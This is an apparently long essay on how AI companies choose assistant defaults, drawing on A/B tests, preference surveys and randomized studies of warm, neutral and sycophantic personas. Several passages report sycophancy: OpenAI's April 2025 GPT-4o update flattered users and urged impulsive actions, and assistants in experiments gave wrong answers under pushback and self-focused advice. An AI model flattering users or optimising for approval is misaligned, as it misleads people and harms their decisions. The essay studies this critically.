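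If *p* rises to 5/6, sessions reach ten exchanges and the net benefit falls to zero. Beyond that point, a person who can foresee how the visit will go stops visiting. Someone with very long sessions may therefore be close to quitting, which a short test would miss.

Use can also rise without people acting on impulse, if each exchange becomes less valuable and people need more of them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. A warm assistant that takes three rounds to give an answer could increase use in the same way.

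The model makes the Agnes result somewhat more encouraging, because an assistant that was merely harder to leave should make people less keen to come back, and the warm group came back more. This reasoning depends on people accurately predicting how worthwhile a visit will be, and lonely or bored people may predict this badly.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company survey users to find out which kind of product it has. It could ask people how long they had wanted to spend and compare that with how long they spent. In the table, people using the third assistant wanted five exchanges and had nine. The company could also check whether people are more or less satisfied after longer sessions.

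### The favourable tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its A/B tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

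Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests of the new model with a small number of users. These tests compare thumbs ratings, people's choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the model. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not specifically test for it. OpenAI relied on the favourable A/B results and launched the model.

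OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI later said that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show this behaviour in enough detail. One reason may be that both training and testing used thumbs ratings. Even with random assignment, a model trained to earn more thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

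The side-by-side comparisons let users choose between replies, which most A/B tests don't. But someone choosing between two replies about a business plan doesn't yet know which advice will turn out to be right. Choosing the more encouraging reply may show little more than which one the person liked reading.

OpenAI's decision to withdraw the update shows that it didn't consider users' approval a sufficient reason to keep it. The company promised to block future launches over doubts like the testers', even when A/B tests look good, and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The withdrawal isn't evidence that most users disliked the update. OpenAI hasn't published the ratings, and many people may have enjoyed the model.

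The company also planned to add an optional trial phase before some launches. Volunteers could help it spot problems, but people who sign up to test AI models are probably unusual users, so their opinions would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

### Experiments with more and less sycophantic assistants

The GPT-4o case might suggest that people generally prefer more sycophancy, but two experiments that assigned it at random found otherwise.

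In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger or how to divide money between a savings account and a fund. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one for a few minutes, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Each person experienced all three conditions over the ten decisions.

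Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Yet talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with having no chatbot. It also made people's answers more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot gave the correct answer less often, and its effect on the gap between people was too small to distinguish from zero.

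People rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. Overall, about 65% asked for the same chatbot. This request is better evidence of preference than a rating, because participants knew it might determine which chatbot they got later. But the alternative was an unspecified "different" chatbot, so some people may have stayed with the one they had just because it was familiar.

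In this experiment, approval and quality both fell as sycophancy increased, but approval fell only slightly. A company watching only approval ratings might have dismissed the difference, even though the more sycophantic chatbot had lost most of its ability to change people's minds.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also tested an assistant that was less sycophantic than usual. They gave one OpenAI model four personas. The baseline had no persona instructions, while the "objective" persona had instructions to put accuracy before agreement and remain respectful. The other two were mildly ("soft") and strongly ("hard") sycophantic. In one study, 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy topics, such as a four-day working week. In the other, 198 people each got feedback from one persona on two emails they had written.

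Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately, by having a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer.

| Persona | Correct answers after pushback | Satisfaction compared with objective (5-point scale) | Exchanges per policy discussion | Gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 3.57 | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.64 | 3.38 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 3.41 | 0.32 |
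| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 3.28 | 0.24 |

A company's conclusion would depend on which measure it used. The objective persona was easily the most accurate under pressure and the least satisfying. People also rated it lower for respect than any other persona, and lower for trust than the baseline. Differences in the number of exchanges and the quality of the final emails were too small to distinguish from chance, so a test that counted only messages would have missed a clear difference in how people felt.

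These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores came from a different task and no participant rated a wrong answer above a right one. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed both how much the assistant agreed and how it sounded. People may have disliked the objective persona for being cold rather than for disagreeing, and a warm assistant that disagreed might have been both accurate and well liked. The emails, about the wrong headphones and a noisy neighbour, were also fairly simple, so better feedback had little room to make a noticeable difference.

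In these experiments, making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic did not make people like it more. Naveed and Fain's results suggest that people may like it less when it is made less sycophantic, at least with instructions like theirs. Conlon and Schwardmann think existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best. That would be unsurprising if companies have been adjusting their models according to users' ratings, and those ratings would then be weak evidence that the current level is good for people.

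### What A/B tests do well

The problems so far mostly come from what companies measure and for how long. Random assignment itself works well, and A/B tests have important advantages over the other evidence on defaults.

A/B tests record what people do with their own work and problems. Participants in the two sycophancy experiments were paid to discuss topics the researchers had picked, while people using Agnes had come for their own reasons and could leave whenever they liked.

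These tests can also be very large. A test on one percent of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would include 10 million people, about a thousand times as many as the Agnes test. If those users varied as much as Agnes's did, the margin of error on chat rounds would shrink from about 17 percentage points either way to about half a point. Effects on small groups, such as people who use an assistant mainly for company, would become measurable.

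A/B tests can help even with users whose choice depends on the default. Opt-out rates can't reveal what these users prefer, but a company can measure how they fare with each default. If those who started with a neutral persona made better decisions and were more satisfied six months later, the company would have a good reason to make neutral the default, even without knowing what anyone would have chosen. For choosing a default, this evidence is arguably more useful than knowing users' preferences.

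To get that evidence, the persona team would need to run its test for months. An Agnes test that stopped after six days would have shown a 3.4% effect on sessions, but the effect may have been closer to 30% by the end of the full test. The team could also ask a random sample from each group whether they were glad they had used the assistant and whether its advice had worked out. Someone who had left a job on the assistant's encouragement could give a much more informed answer after three months than by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. If users had a visible switch between personas, the team could record their choices in the same test.

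### Averages that hide opposite tastes

Even a long test with a good measure can mislead if the team looks only at the average. If 60% of users like warmth and 40% find it irritating, the overall share of users still using the assistant after three months won't show that split.

| Users | Still there with warm | Still there with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Like warmth (60%) | 80% | 60% |
| Find warmth irritating (40%) | 50% | 80% |
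| Everyone | 68% | 68% |

Tone matters to both groups, and 80% of users would stay if everyone got the persona that suited them. But the test would show no difference between the personas, so the team might wrongly conclude that tone doesn't matter.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows how much an A/B test can reveal about the number of people a change harms. Here, those are the people who would stay with a neutral assistant but leave a warm one. With 68% of each group staying, they could make up anywhere from 0% to 32% of users, because the 32% who leave the warm assistant might all have stayed with the neutral one. Testing more users wouldn't narrow that range, since nobody can observe the same person under both conditions.

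Knowing something about users in advance can narrow the range. If the team could tell the two groups apart before the test, it would see retention among the irritated 40% fall from 80% to 50% with warmth. At least 30% of that group, or 12% of all users, must therefore leave because of the warmth. The range becomes 12% to 32%, and the team could no longer call the change harmless.

Li and colleagues did this kind of breakdown by opening message. None of their three groups used Agnes significantly less in the first session with the warm persona, so the breakdown gave no sign of opposite reactions between groups. But two people who both open by asking for a slide deck may want very different tones from the assistant, and their opening messages wouldn't show it.

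## What people say they want from AI

The persona team could look for opposite tastes among its users by asking them which persona they want. A survey also seems to avoid the problem of defaults. People can answer without finding or changing a setting, so the team would hear from those who never open the settings page. The team could also ask about personas it hasn't built yet.

### How defaults get into survey answers

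People judge what they want by the assistants they know. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews that the company's own AI interviewer conducted with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. People who strongly disliked Claude's manner had probably left for another assistant, and those who stayed knew it better than most alternatives. Interviewing more Claude users wouldn't correct for either effect.

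Other people describe their ideal assistant before they have used one. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,500 people in late 2023 how an AI should behave. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of them two years later. Nearly one in five of this group had never used a language model when first surveyed, so they had little basis for knowing whether they would enjoy a blunt one.

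The follow-up also shows how a survey can have its own default. The researchers showed people what they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. That suggests stable preferences, but agreeing with a finished statement is easier than writing a new one. When people could edit their statements, 47% did, though mostly in small ways.

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) measured how much more often people choose an option in a questionnaire when it is described as the current one. They gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions, such as how a highway commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When none of the four possible splits was described as the current one, 18% of students chose to spend 70% of the budget on cars. When that split was described as the current one, 52% chose it. When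 a different split was, 16% chose it.

The 18% comes from only 28 students, and the current option was always listed first, which may have made people more likely to choose it. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated the budget question twice with the options shuffled, with just over 300 people each time, and still found the effect. The odds of choosing a split were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the current one, enough to raise an option's share from 25% to about 45%.

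Across all their multiple-choice questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a simple pattern. If a share *n* of people choose an option when all are on an equal footing, then

share when it is the current option = 0.17 + 0.83*n*

share when another option is current = 0.83*n*.

It is as if 17 people in every 100 chose whichever option was described as current and the other 83 ignored the description. If four personas were otherwise equally popular, the one described as current would get about 38% of the votes and the others about 21% each. This 17-point gap is in the middle of the range of default effects in the privacy experiments, so a survey that identifies the current persona may not avoid the default effect at all.

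Scales have the same problem. Samuelson and Zeckhauser told students how much water a town had received in an earlier drought, then asked them how much to allocate to it in a new one. Raising the earlier figure by 200,000 acre-feet raised the average answer by about 47,000, nearly a quarter of the increase. Likewise, people told that their assistant's warmth is set to 80 out of 100 might ask for more warmth than people told that it is set to 40.

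Asking people whether the description influenced them probably won't help. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to students, most accepted the general pattern but doubted that it applied to them.

Xiao and colleagues found little or no consistent effect in one of their four scenarios, about the colour of a new car. One explanation they offer is that most people already know which colours they like. Users who have used both warm and blunt assistants may know which they prefer equally well, but those who have used only a warm one probably don't.

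The persona team could shuffle the options and not mention the current one. But it couldn't make people forget what they already use, and one of ChatGPT's personalities is called Default. Hiding the names would help, but it could also make the survey worse at predicting behaviour. Samuelson and Zeckhauser recall that Coca-Cola drinkers preferred the new recipe by a large margin in blind taste tests, but the old recipe outsold it three to one once people could see which was which.

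### Stated priorities and rated answers

PRISM recorded both what people said they wanted from AI and how they rated real answers. Participants first used sliders to show how important various attributes of an AI's answers were to them. They then chatted with AI models about topics of their choice. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

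*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the sliders with the ratings for 1,396 of these people, who had rated 29,347 opening answers from 21 models. The sliders alone don't reveal much, because people can rate everything highly without having to choose. Average importance was about 90 out of 100 for helpfulness, 89 for factual answers and 87 for good writing. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at how important each person found an attribute compared with the others. They used seven attributes, including safety, creativity, a range of viewpoints and agreement with the person's own values.

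Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly linked to ratings. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Lists and headings were linked to scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" to scores 2.1 points lower. Relevance to the message was linked to scores 3.7 points higher, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference.

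Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about an attribute also rewarded it more in their ratings. The result depended on how they measured the attribute. A zero in the table means that people who prioritised an attribute rewarded it no more than others did.

| How the researchers measured an attribute | Example for "factual" | Average link between priority and reward |
|---|---|---|
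| A text feature chosen to match it | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| A weighted mix of twelve text features | The mix that best predicts which answers people find factual | 0.33 |
| Other participants' opinions of the model | How factual they found that model's answers | 0.85 |

People who said they wanted factual answers tended to favour models that other people found factual. This link disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with opinions about the wrong attribute. So the sliders contain real information about what people like.

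The zero in the top row may be due more to poor measures than to people's lack of self-knowledge. People found longer answers more factual, but the numbers and names in an answer made almost no difference. A company that asks users to rate factual accuracy could therefore end up rewarding length. Part of the gap could also exist because the opinions in the bottom row average many people's judgements, which makes them more reliable than a measurement of one answer.

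Specific requests were more informative about length than the sliders. In written comments after their conversations, 7% of people asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. People who more often asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, including later ones. Their relative priorities on the sliders didn't predict this. (Chen and colleagues found the requests with software that missed about four in five of them, so the true percentages are probably higher.)

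People's explanations for their choices have a similar limit. People who said they chose an answer because it was informative usually did find it informative, but their explanations had little connection with the text's measured features. The persona team can therefore learn from a survey that users find an assistant "caring" without learning which phrases create that impression.

Personal information barely helped Chen and colleagues predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model based on everyone's ratings was right 65.8% of the time, and adding a person's stated priorities never detectably improved it. The most useful personal information, such as written comments from other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. A better model of what people like in general, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

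Chen and colleagues also found lasting differences in what people wanted, especially in how much they rewarded length. But half of the participants had six or fewer conversations, too few to identify their individual tastes. When the researchers split each person's conversations in two and estimated their tastes from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated.

PRISM-X supports the same conclusion. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants first answers from four unlabelled models and asked them to choose a favourite. Participants chose a model trained partly on their own earlier ratings 31.8% of the time, and one trained on everyone's ratings without personal tailoring 28.5% of the time. They chose an untailored standard model 22.0% of the time, and a model with a written description of them in its instructions 17.7% of the time. The last result is weaker evidence against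 using written descriptions than it seems, because that model's answers were also the shortest.

The finding about length may not apply to current assistants. The original PRISM models had instructions to stay within 50 words, and about 13% of their answers broke off mid-sentence. People may have preferred longer answers because they were more complete, and they might not prefer 800 words to 500.

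### Written instructions and past choices

PRISM participants' ratings did not affect how much they were paid, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) used a task with real payments. In the study, 267 American adults chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

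For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using the same Claude model. They gave one agent the person's written instructions and the other the person's first 13 choices, and had both predict the new choices. Either agent's decisions could determine the person's bonus, so people had good reason to write clear instructions.

The agent given a person's past choices predicted correctly 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent given instructions and 65% for one given no information about the person. Past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. This split is less reliable than the averages, because the average gap between the two agents is less than half a question out of 13, so for many people the better agent may have been ahead by one lucky prediction.

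Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people finding it hard to put their preferences into words. They had Claude describe each person's preferences based on the first 13 choices, and an agent given this description was right 73% of the time. Claude's descriptions were also more than six times as long as people's own. When one agent did better than the other, only 56% of people had picked the better one to act for them, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

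A person's past choices can reflect their mistakes as well as their preferences. For example, many people choose $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but then choose a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so by the standard theory of rational choice, people who took the $30 the first time should choose the 25% chance of $30 the second time.

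Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. The two agents did about equally well for people with no reversals. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent given instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent given past choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse themselves have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But if the reversals are mistakes, the agent given past choices may just be better at repeating them.

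The scoring can't settle this, because it counts a prediction as correct whenever it matches the person's later choice, wise or not. Someone might write "always take the higher average payout" and then get nervous and choose the lower one. The agent that followed the instruction would lose a point, even if the person still thought the rule was right.

Ratings of AI answers can contain mistakes too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, even though sycophancy could harm their judgement. In PRISM-X, among conversations of the same length, people also rated the more sycophantic ones higher, and the models trained on people's ratings became more sycophantic.

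### Whether stated wishes are cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. What people say about honesty looks like a good example. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality in an AI. Yet Naveed and Fain's own participants were least satisfied with the persona that was most accurate under pressure. If what people say about honesty is cheap talk, the persona team should ignore it and look at what users reward.

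But those participants may have objected to the accurate persona's tone rather than its accuracy. Stated choices can also have consequences, as when Conlon and Schwardmann let people's requests help decide which chatbot they got next. People asked to keep the newer GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points.

Ellis and Huang's experiment is stronger evidence against the cheap-talk view. Participants stood to lose money if they wrote bad instructions, but their instructions still did worse than past choices. If people are sincere but struggle to express what they want, a company should ask better questions rather than stop asking.

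The opposite view is that stated wishes are the only evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. It is right that choices and ratings have an important weakness, since they can reflect what people enjoy rather than what they would endorse. A writer who enjoys praise may sincerely say that she wants criticism, and her thumbs-up ratings for praise don't prove her wrong. A team that treated every such conflict as a mistake in the survey could never discover that people want to behave differently.

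People also act on their considered wishes, so "only" is too strong. If the writer tells her assistant to criticise every draft and leaves that instruction in place for a year, that is better evidence of what she wants than any survey answer. Moving a slider for a few seconds takes little reflection, and some people may say they want honesty because it sounds respectable.

What people say they want is weak evidence of which answer they will pick next, but it can be good evidence of what they would endorse. It is most convincing when they have tried the alternatives and the question mentions what they would have to give up. Almost everyone will say that accuracy is important. Fewer might say they want to hear about the flaws in their business plan even if it spoils the conversation, so asking about that would be more informative.

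### Questions that surveys answer better

Some questions about what people want from AI don't correspond to any setting. Anthropic found that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Clicks in Claude could not have shown this, and the result is more credible because it is unflattering to the company that published it.

Surveys are also better for finding out how people feel about being studied. In PRISM-X, participants rated the acceptability of different ways for an AI to learn their preferences. They gave an average of 74 out of 100 to methods that relied on what people deliberately told the AI, such as stated preferences and ratings, and 53 to methods that inferred preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits. A company can't find this out by observing people's behaviour, because being observed is part of what they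 object to.

Even for something as simple as which assistant people like best, asking them can work better than observing their behaviour. In PRISM-X, participants' ratings and the prices they said they would pay identified the same favourite 72% of the time. These and other direct measures agreed with behavioural measures, such as which model people spoke to first or how much they typed, only about 30–39% of the time. The amount people type and the number of chat rounds are poor measures of how much they like an assistant.

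A survey can also explain an opt-out rate. The persona team could ask the 80% who kept the warm persona whether they knew they could change it. The answers would be imperfect because some people would wrongly say they knew, but settings data doesn't show who knew at all.

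## Whether using an AI changes what people want from it

Some of the 80% who kept the warm persona may know they could change it, but keep it because they have come to like it. If so, Goldin and Reck's assumption of stable preferences fails, and the opt-out rate is low partly because the default changed what users wanted.

Suppose that at sign-up 40 of every 100 users would prefer the warm default persona and 60 the neutral one, and that half of the 60 come to prefer warmth after using it. Six months later, 70 want warmth. A survey would show this if users answered honestly, and so would the opt-out rate if effort and inattention kept no one from switching. But neither would show that 30 of the 70 acquired their preference from the default.

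In the Agnes AI test, the warm persona's effect on return visits grew over the 18 days. This is consistent with users coming to want warmth more, but doesn't prove it. Better evidence comes from studies that ask people what they want, randomly assign them different experiences, and then ask again.

### Five minutes with a human or an AI

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments in which American adults recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an AI or human listener, regardless of their preference, and told them which they had. Each person exchanged text messages with their listener for five minutes. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6, and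 human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. The results cover 944 people who shared an experience.

About two-thirds of participants first chose the AI, and their main reason seems to have been fear of being judged. On a seven-point scale, people who chose the AI expected it to be 1.93 points less judgemental than a human, but expected about the same emotional support from either. People who chose a human expected no difference in judgement, but 2.24 points more emotional support from the human.

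These first choices were a good predictor of who would like the AI. Among people who had chosen it, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who got a human, and they also found it more empathic. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI scored no higher than a human for empathy or enjoyment, but about half a point higher for satisfaction. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathic in both groups, so the difference lay in how people received them. People may have chosen the AI because it suited them, rather than enjoying it more because they had chosen it.

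Afterwards, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would choose AI or a human next time. Of those assigned to the AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. The effect was about as strong whether people had first wanted a human or the AI. A random five-minute assignment produced a gap of about 25 percentage points, near the top of the range of default effects in the privacy experiments.

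Shi and colleagues describe this as the AI making people more willing to choose it again, but most of the change seems to have occurred among people assigned to a human. The share of them choosing AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% afterwards, while the share among people assigned to the AI only rose from about 68% to 70.1%. The comparison is rough, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger", and there was no group that skipped the conversation. But the drop fits the finding that people who talked to a stranger rated humans 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected. Many of those who chose AI to avoid judgement had apparently been too pessimistic about other people.

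People who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. Those who had first wanted a human ended up rating it as highly as the AI's supporters had at the start.

Shi and colleagues point out that people answered right after the conversation, so the gap may partly reflect what was freshest in their minds. Some may have answered strategically, hoping to get the opposite of what they asked for. The human was also a stranger, while in everyday life the alternative to an AI is often a friend, a partner or a therapist. Assignment was not perfectly random either, since people went to the AI group if the software couldn't pair them with a human within three minutes.

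### A month of daily conversations

To find out whether such shifts happen outside the laboratory, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Before and after the study, they asked participants whom they would want to talk to about personal issues, and participants could choose both an AI and a human.

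| Daily conversations | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

A month of daily use barely changed whether people chose an AI or a human when the conversations weren't about personal matters. When people could choose the topic, only about one conversation in ten involved emotional support, but the share choosing AI rose nearly as much as it did with personal topics. The share choosing a human fell by less, and that fall could be due to chance. Even after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people chose a human than an AI.

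The first figures in each row are a reason for caution. Before the study, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of similar size, random assignment would rarely produce a gap that large. Dropout may explain it. The 981 are about half of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey, and people who hated confiding in an AI had good reason to quit if that was their daily task. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's starting answers, but no adjustment can show how the people who dropped out would have changed.

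The persona team would learn more from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that randomly assigned personas. The researchers adjusted one model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and keen to build a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

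On a 100-point scale, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People had tired a little of the warm versions, and those with a cold one had grown to like it more. A company that collected ratings on the first day would therefore overestimate how much warmth adds to engagement in the long run. The result also suggests that some people would grow to like whichever default they were given.

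People with the warmer versions enjoyed them less over time, yet ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. They also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Much of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the assistant, so it may partly be a reaction to the study ending. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a month later. The 25-point gap that Shi and colleagues found after five minutes might also have shrunk if they had measured it later.

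Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that most people who come to confide in an AI over time do so through ordinary tasks, without having decided to. For example, someone who wants help with a tense email to a colleague might complain about the colleague, get a sympathetic reply, and be more likely to bring the colleague up next time. If so, an assistant's default tone can change what people want from it, even when they came for help with writing and never thought about personas.

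### Sycophantic AI and other people

An assistant could also change how people see the alternatives to it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, with American adults who wanted advice on a personal situation. Both assistants in the study ran on GPT-4o, but the "sycophantic" one actively affirmed people's views, while the "neutral" one gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

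In the first study, 228 people said how important various kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. They wanted more emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.64) from the person, but about equal amounts of practical information from both. In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with one of the assistants. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.73), but no higher for information. The sycophantic assistant therefore provided what people in the first study had said they mainly wanted from friends and family.

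The third study asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to for advice, talk to one of the assistants, and then imagine discussing the same situation with that person. People who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26). These effects are small, the second conversation was imagined, and people may have felt they had talked enough just because the first conversation helped.

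In the fourth study, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic assistant, the neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations, mostly about doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their lower inclination to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). With an effect that size, a random member of the sycophantic group would lean further towards the AI than a random member of the neutral group about 55% of the time.

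This is weak evidence that people's preferences changed. The question was about the assistant each person had been using, so the two groups were judging different products. People may simply have been more willing to return to an assistant they liked better. The gap also appeared early and then persisted. If preferences had been changing gradually, it should have widened.

The results for satisfaction are harder to explain that way, because both groups were rating the people already in their lives. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent no less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by people. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop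 in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the AI had raised the standard people used to judge their relationships.

They may be right, but people's social lives could also have become worse. The sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people were more willing to act on it. Following it might well have made their three weeks with friends less pleasant. The 41% doesn't rule this out, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how well understood people felt, and an argument with a friend could lower both that feeling and satisfaction. If people's standard had risen, they should perhaps also have felt less understood by others, but any change in that feeling was too small to distinguish from chance.

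### Learning, habit and a changed standard

These studies suggest three reasons someone might come to prefer an assistant they didn't want at first. They may learn that it is better than they expected. They may start using it out of habit, without comparing it with anything else. Or using it may change their standards, so that a neutral reply that once seemed fine now seems cold.

A company could tell these explanations apart by continuing to follow users after their choices change. The table lists what to expect under each explanation if people use a warm assistant for some time.

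| Why people now prefer it | After several weeks without it | Their ratings of a neutral assistant | If they use both for equal periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learned that it is good | The preference lasts | Stay the same | They choose the same one whichever came first |
| It became a habit | The preference fades | Stay the same | They lean towards the one they used most recently |
| It changed their standard | The preference fades as they readjust | Fall | The neutral one does worse if it comes second |

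Real cases will be mixed, but even one of these measurements would help. The team could show the same neutral reply to long-standing users of the warm persona and to people who had never used the product. If the long-standing users rated it lower than the non-users did, and had not done so when they joined, their standard had probably changed.

Learning best explains the results of Shi and colleagues' experiments. Five minutes is too short to form a habit, and people's beliefs about their partners changed along with their choices. In the 28-day study, a general habit of using ChatGPT should also have affected the people who discussed non-personal topics, since they used it every day. Those people hadn't learned what it was like to confide in ChatGPT. A narrower habit of bringing personal problems to an AI could still explain some of the shift.

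Kirk and colleagues' results look more like habit, because people's enjoyment of a warm assistant fell while their wish for AI companionship rose. If they had discovered that the assistant was better than they thought, they should have gone on enjoying it. Ibrahim and colleagues offer the best evidence of a changed standard, though it rests on a difference of 0.19 points.

Opt-out rates among experienced users aren't necessarily a better guide to what people want than rates among beginners. Experienced users apply the same tastes with better information, but those who keep a default learn about only one option. Suppose a user would enjoy a warm assistant at 6 out of 10 and a neutral one at 7, but expects 5 from anything she hasn't tried. She will keep whichever one she is given, because it is better than she expects the other to be. The default therefore determines which assistant she uses,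 even though her tastes never change and everything she learns is true. Shi and colleagues' participants were in much the same position, since each group learned something good about the partner it happened to get.

Habit and new standards can change people's choices without improving them. A user who keeps a warm persona out of habit would have kept a neutral one for the same reason. The later choice is sometimes still better, because people can form habits around things that suit them, and someone who finally meets a good listener may be right to expect more from friends. The choice alone doesn't show whether it is an improvement.

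### Whether the earlier or the later preference should count

People may not start with a definite preference that experience then changes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic raised this doubt in experiments with pairs of bets, beginning in the 1970s. Many people chose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second bet when asked what each was worth. This work led to the view that people often have no existing preference to report, so they construct one when asked, and the form of the question affects the result.

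Experience with an AI could fill a gap in someone's preferences in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some gaps have only one resolution, which people can reach by observation or reflection. Someone who has never used a blunt assistant may have a gap of this kind, and trying one would reveal what she wanted all along. Other gaps could be resolved either way, depending on what she tries first. In that case, the default doesn't override an earlier preference, because there was none. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) similarly distinguish preferences that change because people learn about the world from preferences that change fundamentally. Earlier and later preferences conflict most sharply when the change is fundamental, because the later self is no better informed than the earlier one.

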